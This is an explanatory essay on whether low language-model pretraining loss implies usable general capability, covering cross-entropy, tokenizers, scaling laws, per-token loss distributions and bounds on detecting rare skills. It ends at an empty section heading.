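# Does low pretraining loss imply usable general capability?

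## What pretraining loss measures and what is claimed for it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network over a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to what actually came next. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, on examples of the behaviour they want or with rewards for good answers, until it works as a chat assistant or a programming tool.

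The main measure of pretraining is the pretraining loss, the average error of the network's predictions. It falls smoothly and predictably as developers use larger networks, more text and more computing power. Some advocates of ever larger models have concluded from this trend that a model with a low enough loss must be capable across the board, because nothing could predict human writing that well without most of the writers' knowledge.

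### How the loss works

Before training starts, developers choose a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into units called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and the full list of possible tokens (the vocabulary) usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. At each position in a text, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position.

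The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token that the model thought certain costs nothing, a token with probability one half costs 0.69, and a token with probability one in a hundred costs 4.6. These figures use natural logarithms, and the unit is then the nat; with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The pretraining loss is the average over all *N* tokens of a text:

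$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Pretraining loss is also commonly called cross-entropy. Researchers normally report it on text held out from training, because a model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it.

Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle." and suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a model gives its tokens these probabilities:

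| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| began | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| whistle | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 13.82 nats, an average of 2.30 over six tokens. Almost half of the total comes from "kettle", which no reader could have guessed from "The". Some knowledge of the world helps predict "whistle". A model that had learned nothing about kettles might give that word a probability of 0.01, which would raise the sentence's average to 2.84.

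Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. Here it is 10, which means the model did as well, on average, as if each token were one of ten equally likely options. A model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity and loss carry the same information, since each can be computed from the other.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

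Suppose a second tokenizer cuts "kettle" and "whistle" into two pieces each. If the model's predictions are otherwise the same, the total loss on the sentence is still 13.82 nats, but it is now divided by eight tokens. The loss per token drops to 1.73 and the perplexity to 5.6, although the model's predictions are no better.

The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. A byte is the unit of storage that holds one plain English letter, and bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes:

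$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The kettle sentence has 28 bytes and scores 0.71 under both tokenizers. The correction can be large in practice. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest for compact language models, reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. The contest's baseline model scored 1.2244 bits per byte with the smaller vocabulary, or about 2.04 nats per token. With the larger vocabulary, the same score would be about 3.14 nats per token.

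Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Untrained models that spread probability evenly over the vocabulary have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should score them all alike. Yet bits per byte gives the best score to a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. They also examined 85 trained models with the same number of layers and the same training documents but different tokenizers, and compared bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with the scores on those benchmarks. The strongest correlation, on school mathematics problems, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise explains part of this weakness, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between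 tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the least noisy benchmark, a test of grammar, showed essentially no correlation (+0.02).

Bits per byte still gives identical predictions identical scores, and it still gives the best possible score only to the true probabilities of the text. Both properties matter for the argument about scaling. It is also still a reasonable way to compare models with different tokenizers, as long as small differences are not given much weight.

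### The floor and the excess

The best possible score is not zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor would often be surprised by the next word. The loss that remains for such a predictor is the entropy floor, and whatever a real model loses above it is the excess loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy floor} + \text{excess loss}$$

Suppose that reports of a fair coin toss end in "heads" or "tails" equally often. The perfect predictor gives each word a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69 nats every time. A model that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, which is 0.51 more than the perfect predictor's. More training could remove this excess, but no model can avoid the other 0.69, because the preceding text does not reveal the result. In general, the excess is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match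 the true ones in every context that occurs.

Nobody can read the floor for ordinary writing off a page in this way, and estimates of it vary. Researchers instead fit curves to the losses of many models and look at where the curves level off. The form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 has become standard:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is now the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that *E* is the loss of an ideal model and should correspond to the entropy of the text, the second term is the error from the network's finite size, and the third is the error from finite training data. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, fitted a law of the same form to models that read raw bytes without a tokenizer.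 But *E* is a fitted number. It equals the text's true entropy if networks of this kind could become perfect predictors given unlimited size and data, and if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the fitted points.

### General and usable

"General capability" here means competence over many kinds of task, including ones the developers did not single out in training. "Usable" means that a user can reliably call on that competence. Usability is harder to achieve than it may look, because most useful work takes many steps.

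A modest gain in predicting single tokens can turn a useless system into a dependable one. A commenter named janus illustrated this with a calculation under nostalgebraist's 2021 blog post *larger language models may disappoint you*. If a task requires about 100 tokens, any one of which can ruin the result, a model that gets each token acceptably right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Nostalgebraist replied that a token is seldom simply right or wrong and that many odd choices do no immediate harm, which helps explain why the quality of ordinary generated prose improves gradually. Janus also called the calculation a simplification. It fits a computer program or a proof better than a letter.

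### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting usable general capability from low loss runs as follows.

1. Loss keeps falling as developers add compute and data, with no new ideas required, so somebody will push it lower.
2. The fall could continue all the way to the entropy floor.
3. A predictor at the floor would need most human skills.
4. Enough of those skills appear at a loss that developers can actually reach.
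5. Developers or users can draw the skills out of the model and put them to work.

The first four steps follow a post in which nost reconstructs "the enthusiast's argument" and credits a rough form of it to two other writers, Gwern and Leo Gao. Nost was writing about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, and accepted the first three steps but rejected the fourth. Nost published the post unfinished and warned that they no longer stood by everything in it, but its breakdown of the argument is still useful whichever side one takes.

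Extensive evidence supports step one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages and found that the loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Their exponent for compute, 0.050, means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. They saw no departure from the trend at the upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. The power law is an empirical finding, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for it as unclear.

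Step two is only a claim about what could happen. nost allowed that the loss might stop falling earlier, when the patterns left in the text are too hard for the models, and thought there was little evidence either way.

Most of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from step three. The world's writing includes advanced geometry textbooks, debates between leading economists, and translations between any two languages that someone can translate, and a model that could not have written the next line of one of these has a slightly higher loss on that line. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) gives rough figures for how loss falls as a model learns, based on watching small networks that predict one character at a time. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces it to about 5, learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning which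 words occur together to somewhat under 3. At about 2 the sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 a few sentences in a row can pass for human. People doing the same task reach about 0.7. Gwern attributes the remaining gap to everything the model still gets wrong, such as cause and effect or who in a story is still alive, and concludes that the last bits take the most intelligence to remove. *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020) similarly suggests that learning grammar closes half of the remaining distance to the minimum loss, staying on topic closes half of what is left, and logical consistency closes half of what is left after that.

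These skills are those of the people who wrote the text, in proportion to how much each wrote. Gao therefore expects a model near the lowest possible loss to understand the world about as well as the average person on the internet. That estimate may be too low, since a perfect predictor would also have to match the best writers whenever the context showed that one of them was writing.

The fourth step is about how fast ability grows with compute. If each visible gain takes ten times the compute, the curves of step one matter a great deal, but if it takes a hundred further factors of ten, they hardly matter. According to nost, enthusiasts rest this step on a single observation, that GPT-3 was plainly more able than GPT-2. Gwern wrote that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that another cut of roughly 30% might bring comparable surprises. The units appear not to match. The 3.3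 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, and is therefore in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a scaling formula that gives nats. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The slip doesn't hurt Gwern's case, since it means that a smaller drop in loss went with the same gain in ability, but it does show how loosely people had connected loss to ability.

The fifth step is not in nost's list, but the conclusion about use depends on it, for a reason given in the post. A base model is trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, which is often not the correct answer, because people make mistakes and a good predictor has to anticipate them. It may therefore answer a question wrongly even when the network could have produced the right answer. Post-training exists largely to close this gap, and experiments are needed to determine how much of the underlying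 ability it recovers.

### Two questions that people run together

"Does low loss imply ability?" can mean two things. The first is whether a model must acquire the skills as its loss approaches the lowest possible value. The second is whether we can predict what a model can do from its particular loss, say 1.8 nats per token.

Models with the same excess loss, meaning loss above the lowest achievable, can differ in capability because their errors can fall in different places. Only models with no excess must all give the same probabilities on real text. Suppose that two models both have an excess of 0.02 nats per token. The first is very slightly wrong on every token. The second matches a perfect predictor on 99% of tokens and has an excess of 2 nats on the remaining 1%, which are the steps of mathematical proofs. On those steps, it typically gives the right token about a seventh of the probability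 that a perfect predictor would. The two models have the same loss, but only the first is any good at proofs.

Step three needs only the claim about the limit. Step four needs something closer to the claim about levels, because forecasting what a model will be able to do from a future loss on a scaling curve assumes that loss determines ability, at least roughly. Gao separated the two claims in 2020. He answered "most likely" to the question of whether models would get close enough to the floor, but said that nobody knows how close is close enough.

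## Which tokens make up the loss

Two models with the same average loss can make their errors in different places, so it matters where the loss in ordinary text falls. It falls very unevenly. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the tokens in a text cost a model 0.1 nats each, 30% cost 1.5 and 20% cost 6. The model gave the cheap tokens a probability of about 90%, the middling ones about 22% and the costly ones about one in 400. Its average loss is

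$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 6 = 0.05 + 0.45 + 1.20 = 1.70$$

The highest-loss fifth of tokens accounts for 71% of the total loss, and the lowest-loss half accounts for 3%. Predicting the lowest-loss half perfectly would lower the average loss by 0.05 nats, the same as reducing the loss on each token in the highest-loss fifth from 6 to 5.75 nats.

In *When Mean CE Fails* ("CE" stands for cross-entropy), Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) measured a real distribution of this kind. They trained a small model of about 34 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, and computed its loss on held-out stories.

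| Loss on the token, in nats | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| under 0.1 | 26.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 20.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 21.0% |
| 1.5 to 5 | 25.8% |
| 5 to 10 | 6.1% |
| over 10 | 0.4% |

The mean token loss was 1.442 nats and the median was 0.609. Even if every token in the three lowest-loss bands had the maximum loss for its band, those bands would contribute only 0.44 nats to the mean. Tokens with losses above 1.5 nats, about a third of the text, therefore account for at least 69% of the total loss.

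Loss is spread more evenly across tokens in ordinary web text than in simple stories, at least for small models. For a model of 355 million parameters on educational web pages, Guo and colleagues report a mean loss of 3.25 nats and a median of 2.46. With a median that high, far fewer tokens can have a loss near zero. Simple stories reuse a small vocabulary and a few plots, which makes much of the text easy to guess.

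### Cheap tokens and costly tokens

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) is the most systematic study here of what makes a token easy to predict. The researchers trained five models of 124 million parameters on the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, varying only the random initial weights and the order of the data. They recorded each model's loss on one million held-out tokens throughout training, then fitted a regression to see which simple features of a token predict its loss late in training.

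How common a token is in the training data accounted for 27% of the variation in loss, and how often it follows the four tokens before it accounted for another 32 or 33 percentage points. The length of the context, how common its words are, the variety of settings in which the token appears and its part of speech together added about two points. So the tokens with low loss are mostly common ones and ones that complete a familiar phrase, while those with high loss are rare or appear in a sequence that the training data seldom contained. The later pieces of a word also have low loss. For example, few tokens other than "icular" make sense after "per" and "pend".

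Part of speech added less than one point. After controlling for the other features, nouns, pronouns and punctuation had lower losses than verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Because this compares words of similar frequency and many nouns are rare, the average noun could still have a higher loss than the average verb. A regression also doesn't give the share of the total loss that comes from names, numbers or dates. Measuring that would require labeling the tokens of a large text by type and adding up the loss for each type.

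The features left 39% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is chance, and some must depend on text more than four tokens back or on knowledge of the subject. For example, one test passage describes "fastlane" as software that "handles tedious tasks so fast", where the next token is "lane" because the writer is repeating the name. Counts of common phrases don't help much in predicting this token, but copying the name from the start of the sentence does. A name can therefore have a high loss at its first mention and a low loss when it is repeated.

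*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed about 100,000 tokens from old books through the training of OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The tokens whose loss had stopped changing after a tenth of the training were mostly punctuation, word endings, connecting words and words such as "the". In mathematical web pages, *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) picked out tokens whose loss kept fluctuating. Most came from messy pages with gibberish, private symbols, timetables and lists of references, though some were conjunctions and punctuation in normal prose. Both descriptions come from reading samples of text, so they show what kinds of token to expect but not in what proportions.

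### Level and difference

One could object that if the tokens with the highest loss are names, numbers and arbitrary formatting, the loss mostly measures things that no amount of intelligence could predict, so a low loss is weak evidence of ability.

That may be true of the level of the loss. The scaling argument, however, depends on how the loss changes from one model to the next. For two models A and B scored on the same *N* tokens, the gap is

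$$L_A - L_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\ell_A(t_n) - \ell_B(t_n)\right)$$

where $\ell_A(t_n)$ is model A's loss on token *n*. A token that costs both models the same amount drops out of the sum, however large the amount is. Seven random digits of a stranger's phone number cost 16.1 nats for any model that treats each digit as equally likely, and they contribute nothing to the comparison.

In the invented example, model A is the one described above, and model B is slightly better, mainly on the middling tokens.

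| Tokens | Share of text | Loss under A | Loss under B | Share of A's total loss | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% | 0% |
| Middling | 30% | 1.50 | 1.30 | 26% | 86% |
| Costly | 20% | 6.00 | 5.95 | 71% | 14% |

The average loss falls from 1.70 to 1.63, a 4% drop, which is roughly what Kaplan and colleagues found for a doubling of the parameters. The high-loss tokens account for most of the loss but very little of the improvement. Someone who looked only at the level of the loss would conclude that it mostly measured how well the model predicts phone numbers.

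The cancellation is not exact in practice. Xia and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones and measured the loss of fully trained OPT models. The larger models had lower loss at every level of corruption, even on sequences made entirely of random tokens. Xia and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at fitting their predictions to the context, even when the context is noise. So some of the fall in loss from small models to large ones can come from better predictions on noise, which is not a useful general capability.

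The kind of name or number also matters. Nobody can predict a stranger's phone number, but the loss on the year of a famous battle is near zero for a model that has learned it and several nats for one that hasn't. Dates, names and figures therefore include some tokens whose loss cancels when two models are compared and others on which the models differ a great deal, so sorting text by its surface type won't separate the two kinds.

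Developers can find out which kinds of document a loss gap between two models comes from. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for a tool used with the Marin language models, describes how to score both models on the same slice of text, such as a sample of code or tables, and report the difference in bits per byte. Each model uses its own tokenizer, and the tool spreads each token's loss over the bytes it covers. The documentation warns that web pages and code may have been in a model's training data, so developers should check a surprising result on a few documents before treating it as evidence of capability.

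### Where the improvement falls

To track improvement token by token, Lin and colleagues took TinyLlama, a small, pretrained open model with about a billion parameters, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and compared the line's values at the start and end of this training.

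- For 26% of tokens, the loss fell by more than 0.2.
- For 51%, it changed by no more than 0.2 and finished at or below the average.
- For 11%, it changed by no more than 0.2 and finished above the average.
- For 12%, it rose by more than 0.2.

Loss fell clearly on about a quarter of the tokens, but it rose on about an eighth, which partly offset the gains. A smooth average loss curve can hide many increases and decreases on individual tokens.

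The split depends on the cutoff, though. The 62% of tokens in the two flat groups could each have improved by nearly 0.2 nats, which would lower the average by up to 0.12 nats, more than the gap between models A and B above. The four shares show where the large changes happened, but not that the flat tokens contributed little. And because TinyLlama had already learned from a lot of general text, many tokens were bound to be easy from the start.

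A token's loss can also stay flat either because the model has already learned the token or because the token is unpredictable. Xia and colleagues counted a token as "already learned" if its perplexity stayed within about 5% of its own average. Lin and colleagues point out the second possibility, which probably explains the 11% of tokens whose loss stayed high in their study.

In Xia and colleagues' data, the tokens that had settled early in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also settled in the larger models, but tokens that had settled in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in the smaller ones. The gap in loss between the two models therefore seems to lie mostly outside the function words and word endings that every model learns early. There may be exceptions, because their criteria classified only about 60% of the tokens.

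Xia and colleagues also found that OPT models of different sizes had closely overlapping losses on the same groups of tokens when their overall perplexity was equal. This helps the scaling argument because it suggests that, within one family, the average loss roughly determines how the loss is distributed across tokens. But all the OPT models shared the same data and tokenizer, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold between families trained differently.

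Chang and colleagues found that after about 1,000 training steps, their models' predictions most resembled counts of how common each token is. Later they most resembled counts of two-token sequences, then three, four and five. By then much of the easily reduced loss had gone, and further training refined predictions for sequences where such counts are a poor guide. This is a rough description of a gradual process, but a loss reduction of a tenth of a nat early in training tends to come from a different kind of improvement than the same reduction later.

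Individual tokens do not improve as smoothly as the average either. Their losses often drop or rise suddenly, at similar times in different training runs. A typical token's learning curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each run saw the data in a different order, so the jumps can't come from the particular examples the model had just seen. Chang and colleagues argue that a model can learn some predictions only after it has learned others. If so, the late part of the loss curve may include abilities that build on earlier ones, although we can't tell from a 124-million-parameter model which abilities those would be in a large one.

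### Recall and skill

Even if the loss on unpredictable tokens cancels between two models, the remaining gap can come from better reasoning or from knowing more facts, which have very different consequences for the claim about general capability.

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued in a July 2024 comment that models are so large because pretraining makes them memorise so much. In the comment, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted, he compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which the candidate has to recite arbitrary passages of the internet from their opening words. He added that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so a model has to absorb both.

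His own example was the SHA hash, a string that a fixed procedure computes from some input and that looks completely random. Some models can recite the hashes of common numbers. A hash from SHA-256, one standard version, has 256 bits, so a model that can't recall or compute it incurs a loss of about 177 nats. Reciting one hash lowers the total loss as much as removing 2 excess nats from each of almost ninety steps in mathematical proofs.

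Hashes are an extreme case, and held-out loss depends less on recall than the example suggests. Memorizing a fact lowers the loss on new documents only if the fact is relevant to them, so recall helps mainly with facts that many writers mention. There are still a great many of those, and a reader with excellent reasoning but no knowledge of the world would predict an encyclopedia poorly.

Xia and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on what larger models add. They generated text using OPT models with 125 million and 30 billion parameters. For each token, they subtracted the large model's probabilities from the small model's and chose among the tokens to which the small model gave the higher probability. The text was grammatical but odd. In one sample, the narrator goes to bed and wakes her husband, only to find that she is still asleep. Larger OPT models had higher perplexity on such text,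 and the GPT-Neo models, which another group had trained on different data, showed a similar trend. Xia and colleagues conclude that small models have much of the grammar and that scale mainly adds other kinds of knowledge.

That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't settle the question Karpathy raised. Knowing that a person can't be awake and asleep at once doesn't fit neatly as either a memorized fact or a skill like algebra. The conclusion also rests on a small number of generated passages. A more direct test would supply the relevant facts in the context and measure how much of the gap between two models remained. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tried to divide the gap this way.

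There is better evidence that tokens differ in what they contribute to a particular skill. Lin and colleagues used their token data to design a training method that counts the loss on only some tokens. They first trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of curated mathematical text. Then they trained the main model on the mathematical web pages, ranking the tokens in each batch by how much higher the main model's loss was than the reference model's. Only the top 60% counted towards the training loss, but the model still read the rest as context.

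On six mathematics tests, the small model averaged 21.5% after ordinary further training and 44.1% after selective training on the same pages. The loss on the omitted tokens rose considerably during selective training. Across the saved versions of the model, accuracy rose as the loss on the selected tokens fell and as the loss on the omitted tokens rose. The ordinary average loss therefore included some tokens on which a lower loss went with lower accuracy in mathematics.

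Most of the benefit depended on the reference model's training data. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference on the same web pages instead of the curated text, the average reached only 24.8%. Filtering out noise gave about 3 points, and the other 19 or so came from a reference model that had seen better mathematical material, some of it written by GPT models. That material was probably much closer to the test questions than a typical web page. Which tokens are useful therefore depends on the purpose. Lin and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and acknowledge that very large models may learn to concentrate on the useful material without help.

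Karpathy expected that better training data would eventually make small models smart but leave gaps in their knowledge of chemistry. TinyStories gives some support to the first half of this. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write fluent stories when trained on its corpus, whereas fluency on ordinary text takes much larger models. But fluent children's stories require very little reasoning, so this result falls far short of showing that general skill can be separated so cleanly from knowledge.

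### The mean and the median

If the average mixes so many things, one might prefer the median, which a few tokens with very high loss can't dominate. Guo and colleagues compared these measures by training models in a way that made the average and median diverge.

Guo and colleagues used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's probabilities for the next token, instead of learning only from the token that came next. The students were the same size as the 34-million-parameter teacher described above. For most students, they kept only the teacher's 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens at each position. They then had Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's language model, rate 200 story continuations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

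| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean loss, the best median loss and the best rating. Its lead over the student trained on all tokens was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was not. Guo and colleagues also rated versions of the teacher and students saved earlier in training. Across all 15 versions, ratings tracked median loss much more closely than mean loss, with rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.19.

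A student trained only on the teacher's most likely options gives the others very little probability, so its loss is high whenever the text contains one of them. The share of tokens with a loss above 10 nats rose from 0.4% for the teacher to 2.9% for the top-5 student, while the student's predictions for typical tokens became sharper. The rating procedure favoured this trade-off because Guo and colleagues generated the stories by sampling only from each model's 40 most likely tokens, so a model's handling of unlikely tokens had little chance to affect the ratings.

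This poses little problem for the scaling argument, which concerns models trained in the ordinary way. Guo and colleagues also trained models from scratch without distillation, varying the size and learning rate. Across 18 checkpoints of these models, the mean loss tracked the ratings as well as the median did, with correlations of about −0.98 for both. The mean and median ranked 96% of pairs of these checkpoints the same way, compared with 51% in the distillation group. Ordinary scaling seems to reduce the loss on low-loss and high-loss tokens together.

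A second experiment gave mixed results. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of them. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, the mean loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346, while accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. Many of the test items with the highest loss were fill-in-the-blank sentences where the model predicted a question mark. It got the same facts right when asked differently, so an arbitrary formatting difference had inflated the mean. But the mean was still lowest at the fourth pass, when accuracy was highest, whereas the median was lowest at the twelfth.

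A more serious problem with using the median to judge general capability is that it ignores how badly a model does on the half of tokens with the highest loss. A model could lose all its ability on the 1% of tokens that belong to proofs without noticeably changing the median. Rare skills can be hard to see even in the mean. Other researchers have kept the average but changed its weights. LongPPL, for example, gives extra weight to tokens that matter in long documents.

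### Tokens as context

All of these measures assign a token's loss to the position where it appears. But a model also uses each token to predict the ones after it, so a token that nobody could have predicted can still carry most of the information in a sentence. In the sentence about the kettle, "kettle" had the highest loss, but it also made "whistle" predictable.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated a token's two roles, as a target to predict and as context, by corrupting the training text. They replaced about 10% of the tokens and trained GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI design, from scratch on 9 billion tokens. The wrong tokens appeared only as targets in one version, only in the context in another, and in both places in a third, as in ordinary faulty text. Yuan and colleagues measured the damage as the rise in loss on clean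 held-out text.

They also used two kinds of wrong token. Some were random draws from the vocabulary, which cost a cleanly trained model 17.4 nats on average. Others were plausible words that a small language model had chosen to fit the preceding text, and these cost only 6.6. (The original tokens at the same positions cost 4.0.)

Plausible and random wrong tokens did similar damage when they served as both targets and context, even though their own losses were very different. The plausible words did less harm than the random ones as targets alone, but more as context alone. The same reversal appeared with two other model families and with models from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At a 10% corruption rate, the differences were between 0.04 and 0.09 nats, about the size of the gap between models A and B. Wrong text that reads naturally has a low loss itself, but it teaches the model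 false connections with whatever follows.

The experiment measures the damage from faulty text with the same average loss, so it doesn't directly show which tokens teach a model its skills. It does weaken any account that judges a token's importance in training by that token's own loss. Yuan and colleagues knew exactly which positions held plausible wrong words, but dropping the loss at those positions did not reduce the damage. Marking the same positions in the input, so that the model could learn to discount them as context, undid about 40% of it.

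## How little a rare skill can change the loss

Some skills matter on very few tokens. Suppose that a skill, such as one kind of proof step, helps predict a fraction *f* of the tokens in ordinary text, and that a model with the skill saves *g* nats on each of them. The skill then lowers the average loss by

$$\Delta L = f \times g$$

If a skill affects one token in 100,000 (*f* = 0.00001) and gives a large improvement of 2 nats on each of those tokens (*g* = 2), the average loss falls by only 0.00002 nats. Based on the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured, a model with a loss of 2 nats would get the same drop from about 0.02% more compute.

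Although the skill is rare as a share of the text, a training set of a trillion tokens would contain ten million tokens on which it matters, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from. But we can't tell from the average loss whether it learned the skill.

### Seeing the difference in held-out text

To compare two models, a developer scores both on the same held-out tokens and averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the per-token differences, σ, divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose σ is 1 nat. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the developer needs

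$$N = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{f g}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2}{0.00002}\right)^2 = 10^{10}$$

Detecting a loss difference of 0.00002 nats at two standard errors takes about ten billion tokens, and more in practice because neighbouring tokens are not independent. With 10 million tokens, two standard errors come to 0.0006 nats, about thirty times the difference. Even if a difference of 0.00002 nats were detected, it could have come from many other small improvements instead of the rare skill.

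nost raised this possibility when describing how step four of the scaling argument could fail. Most of the abilities people care about might lie in a last sliver of loss just above the entropy floor, so thin that ordinary validation sets couldn't distinguish it from sampling noise.

Nearly all the noise in this calculation comes from tokens that have nothing to do with the skill. If the two models differed only where the skill matters, 400,000 tokens would be enough, and about four of them would involve the skill. Someone who knows where the skill matters can collect a few hundred examples and measure the loss on those alone, where the gap is 2 nats, much as a good benchmark does. So a rare skill is easy to test for once someone has thought of it, but it is very hard to infer from a loss curve that a model has a skill nobody has tested.

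### What a low average guarantees

We can also run the calculation backwards and ask what a low average rules out. Let *e* be a model's average excess loss. A context is the text before a token, and in every context the excess, averaged over the possible next tokens, is zero or more. Suppose that a skill matters in a share *f* of contexts, with average excess $e_f$ there and $e_o$ in all the others. Then

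$$e = f e_f + (1-f)\, e_o \;\ge\; f e_f \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_f \le \frac{e}{f}$$

The limit *e*/*f* is the worst case, in which the model is perfect everywhere else and all its excess falls on this one skill.

An excess in nats is hard to picture, but a standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns it into a statement about probabilities. The total variation between the model's predictions and the true ones is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of next tokens. It is 0 when the predictions agree and 1 when they have nothing in common. Take the set of tokens that the model underrates in some context, and let *p* be the set's true probability and *q* the model's. The total variation is then *p* − *q*. Lumping the tokens into "in the set" and "outside it" can't increase the excess, so the excess in that context is at least

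$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This expression is never smaller than $2(p-q)^2$. The two are equal, at zero, when *q* = *p*. As *q* changes, the difference between them changes at the rate $(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right)$. Because $q(1-q)$ is at most a quarter, the second bracket is never negative, and the difference therefore grows whichever way *q* moves from *p*. So the total variation in a context is at most the square root of half the excess. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, which gives, over all the skill's contexts,

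$$\text{average total variation} \le \sqrt{\frac{e_f}{2}} \le \sqrt{\frac{e}{2f}}$$

Total variation can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is empty until *e* falls below 2*f*. (A different inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, always stays below 1, but it still allows 0.93 at an excess of 2 nats.)

| Share of contexts where the skill matters | Bound at *e* = 0.1 | Bound at *e* = 0.01 | Bound at *e* = 0.001 |
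|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 100 | none | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | none | 0.71 |
| 1 in 100,000 | none | none | none |

This guarantee is meaningful for common skills, and it holds regardless of how the model works or was trained. If a skill matters in a tenth of contexts and the average excess is 0.01 nats, the model's probabilities there are off by at most 0.22 on average. A model that lacked basic grammar could not reach such a loss. For a skill that is a thousand times rarer, the same guarantee requires an excess a thousand times smaller. The skill with *f* = 0.00001 gets no guarantee until the excess drops below 0.00002 nats.

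The *f* in the bound is how often the skill is needed in the text used to measure the loss. A skill that is needed for only one in 100,000 tokens of web text may be needed for one in ten tokens of a mathematician's work.

But the bound describes the worst case. If an excess loss of 0.01 nats were spread evenly over all contexts, the model's total variation distance from the true distribution would be at most 0.07 in each of them, however rare. A low average loss is compatible with large errors on rare skills only if training can leave the excess concentrated on them.

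### A mixture of a good model and noise

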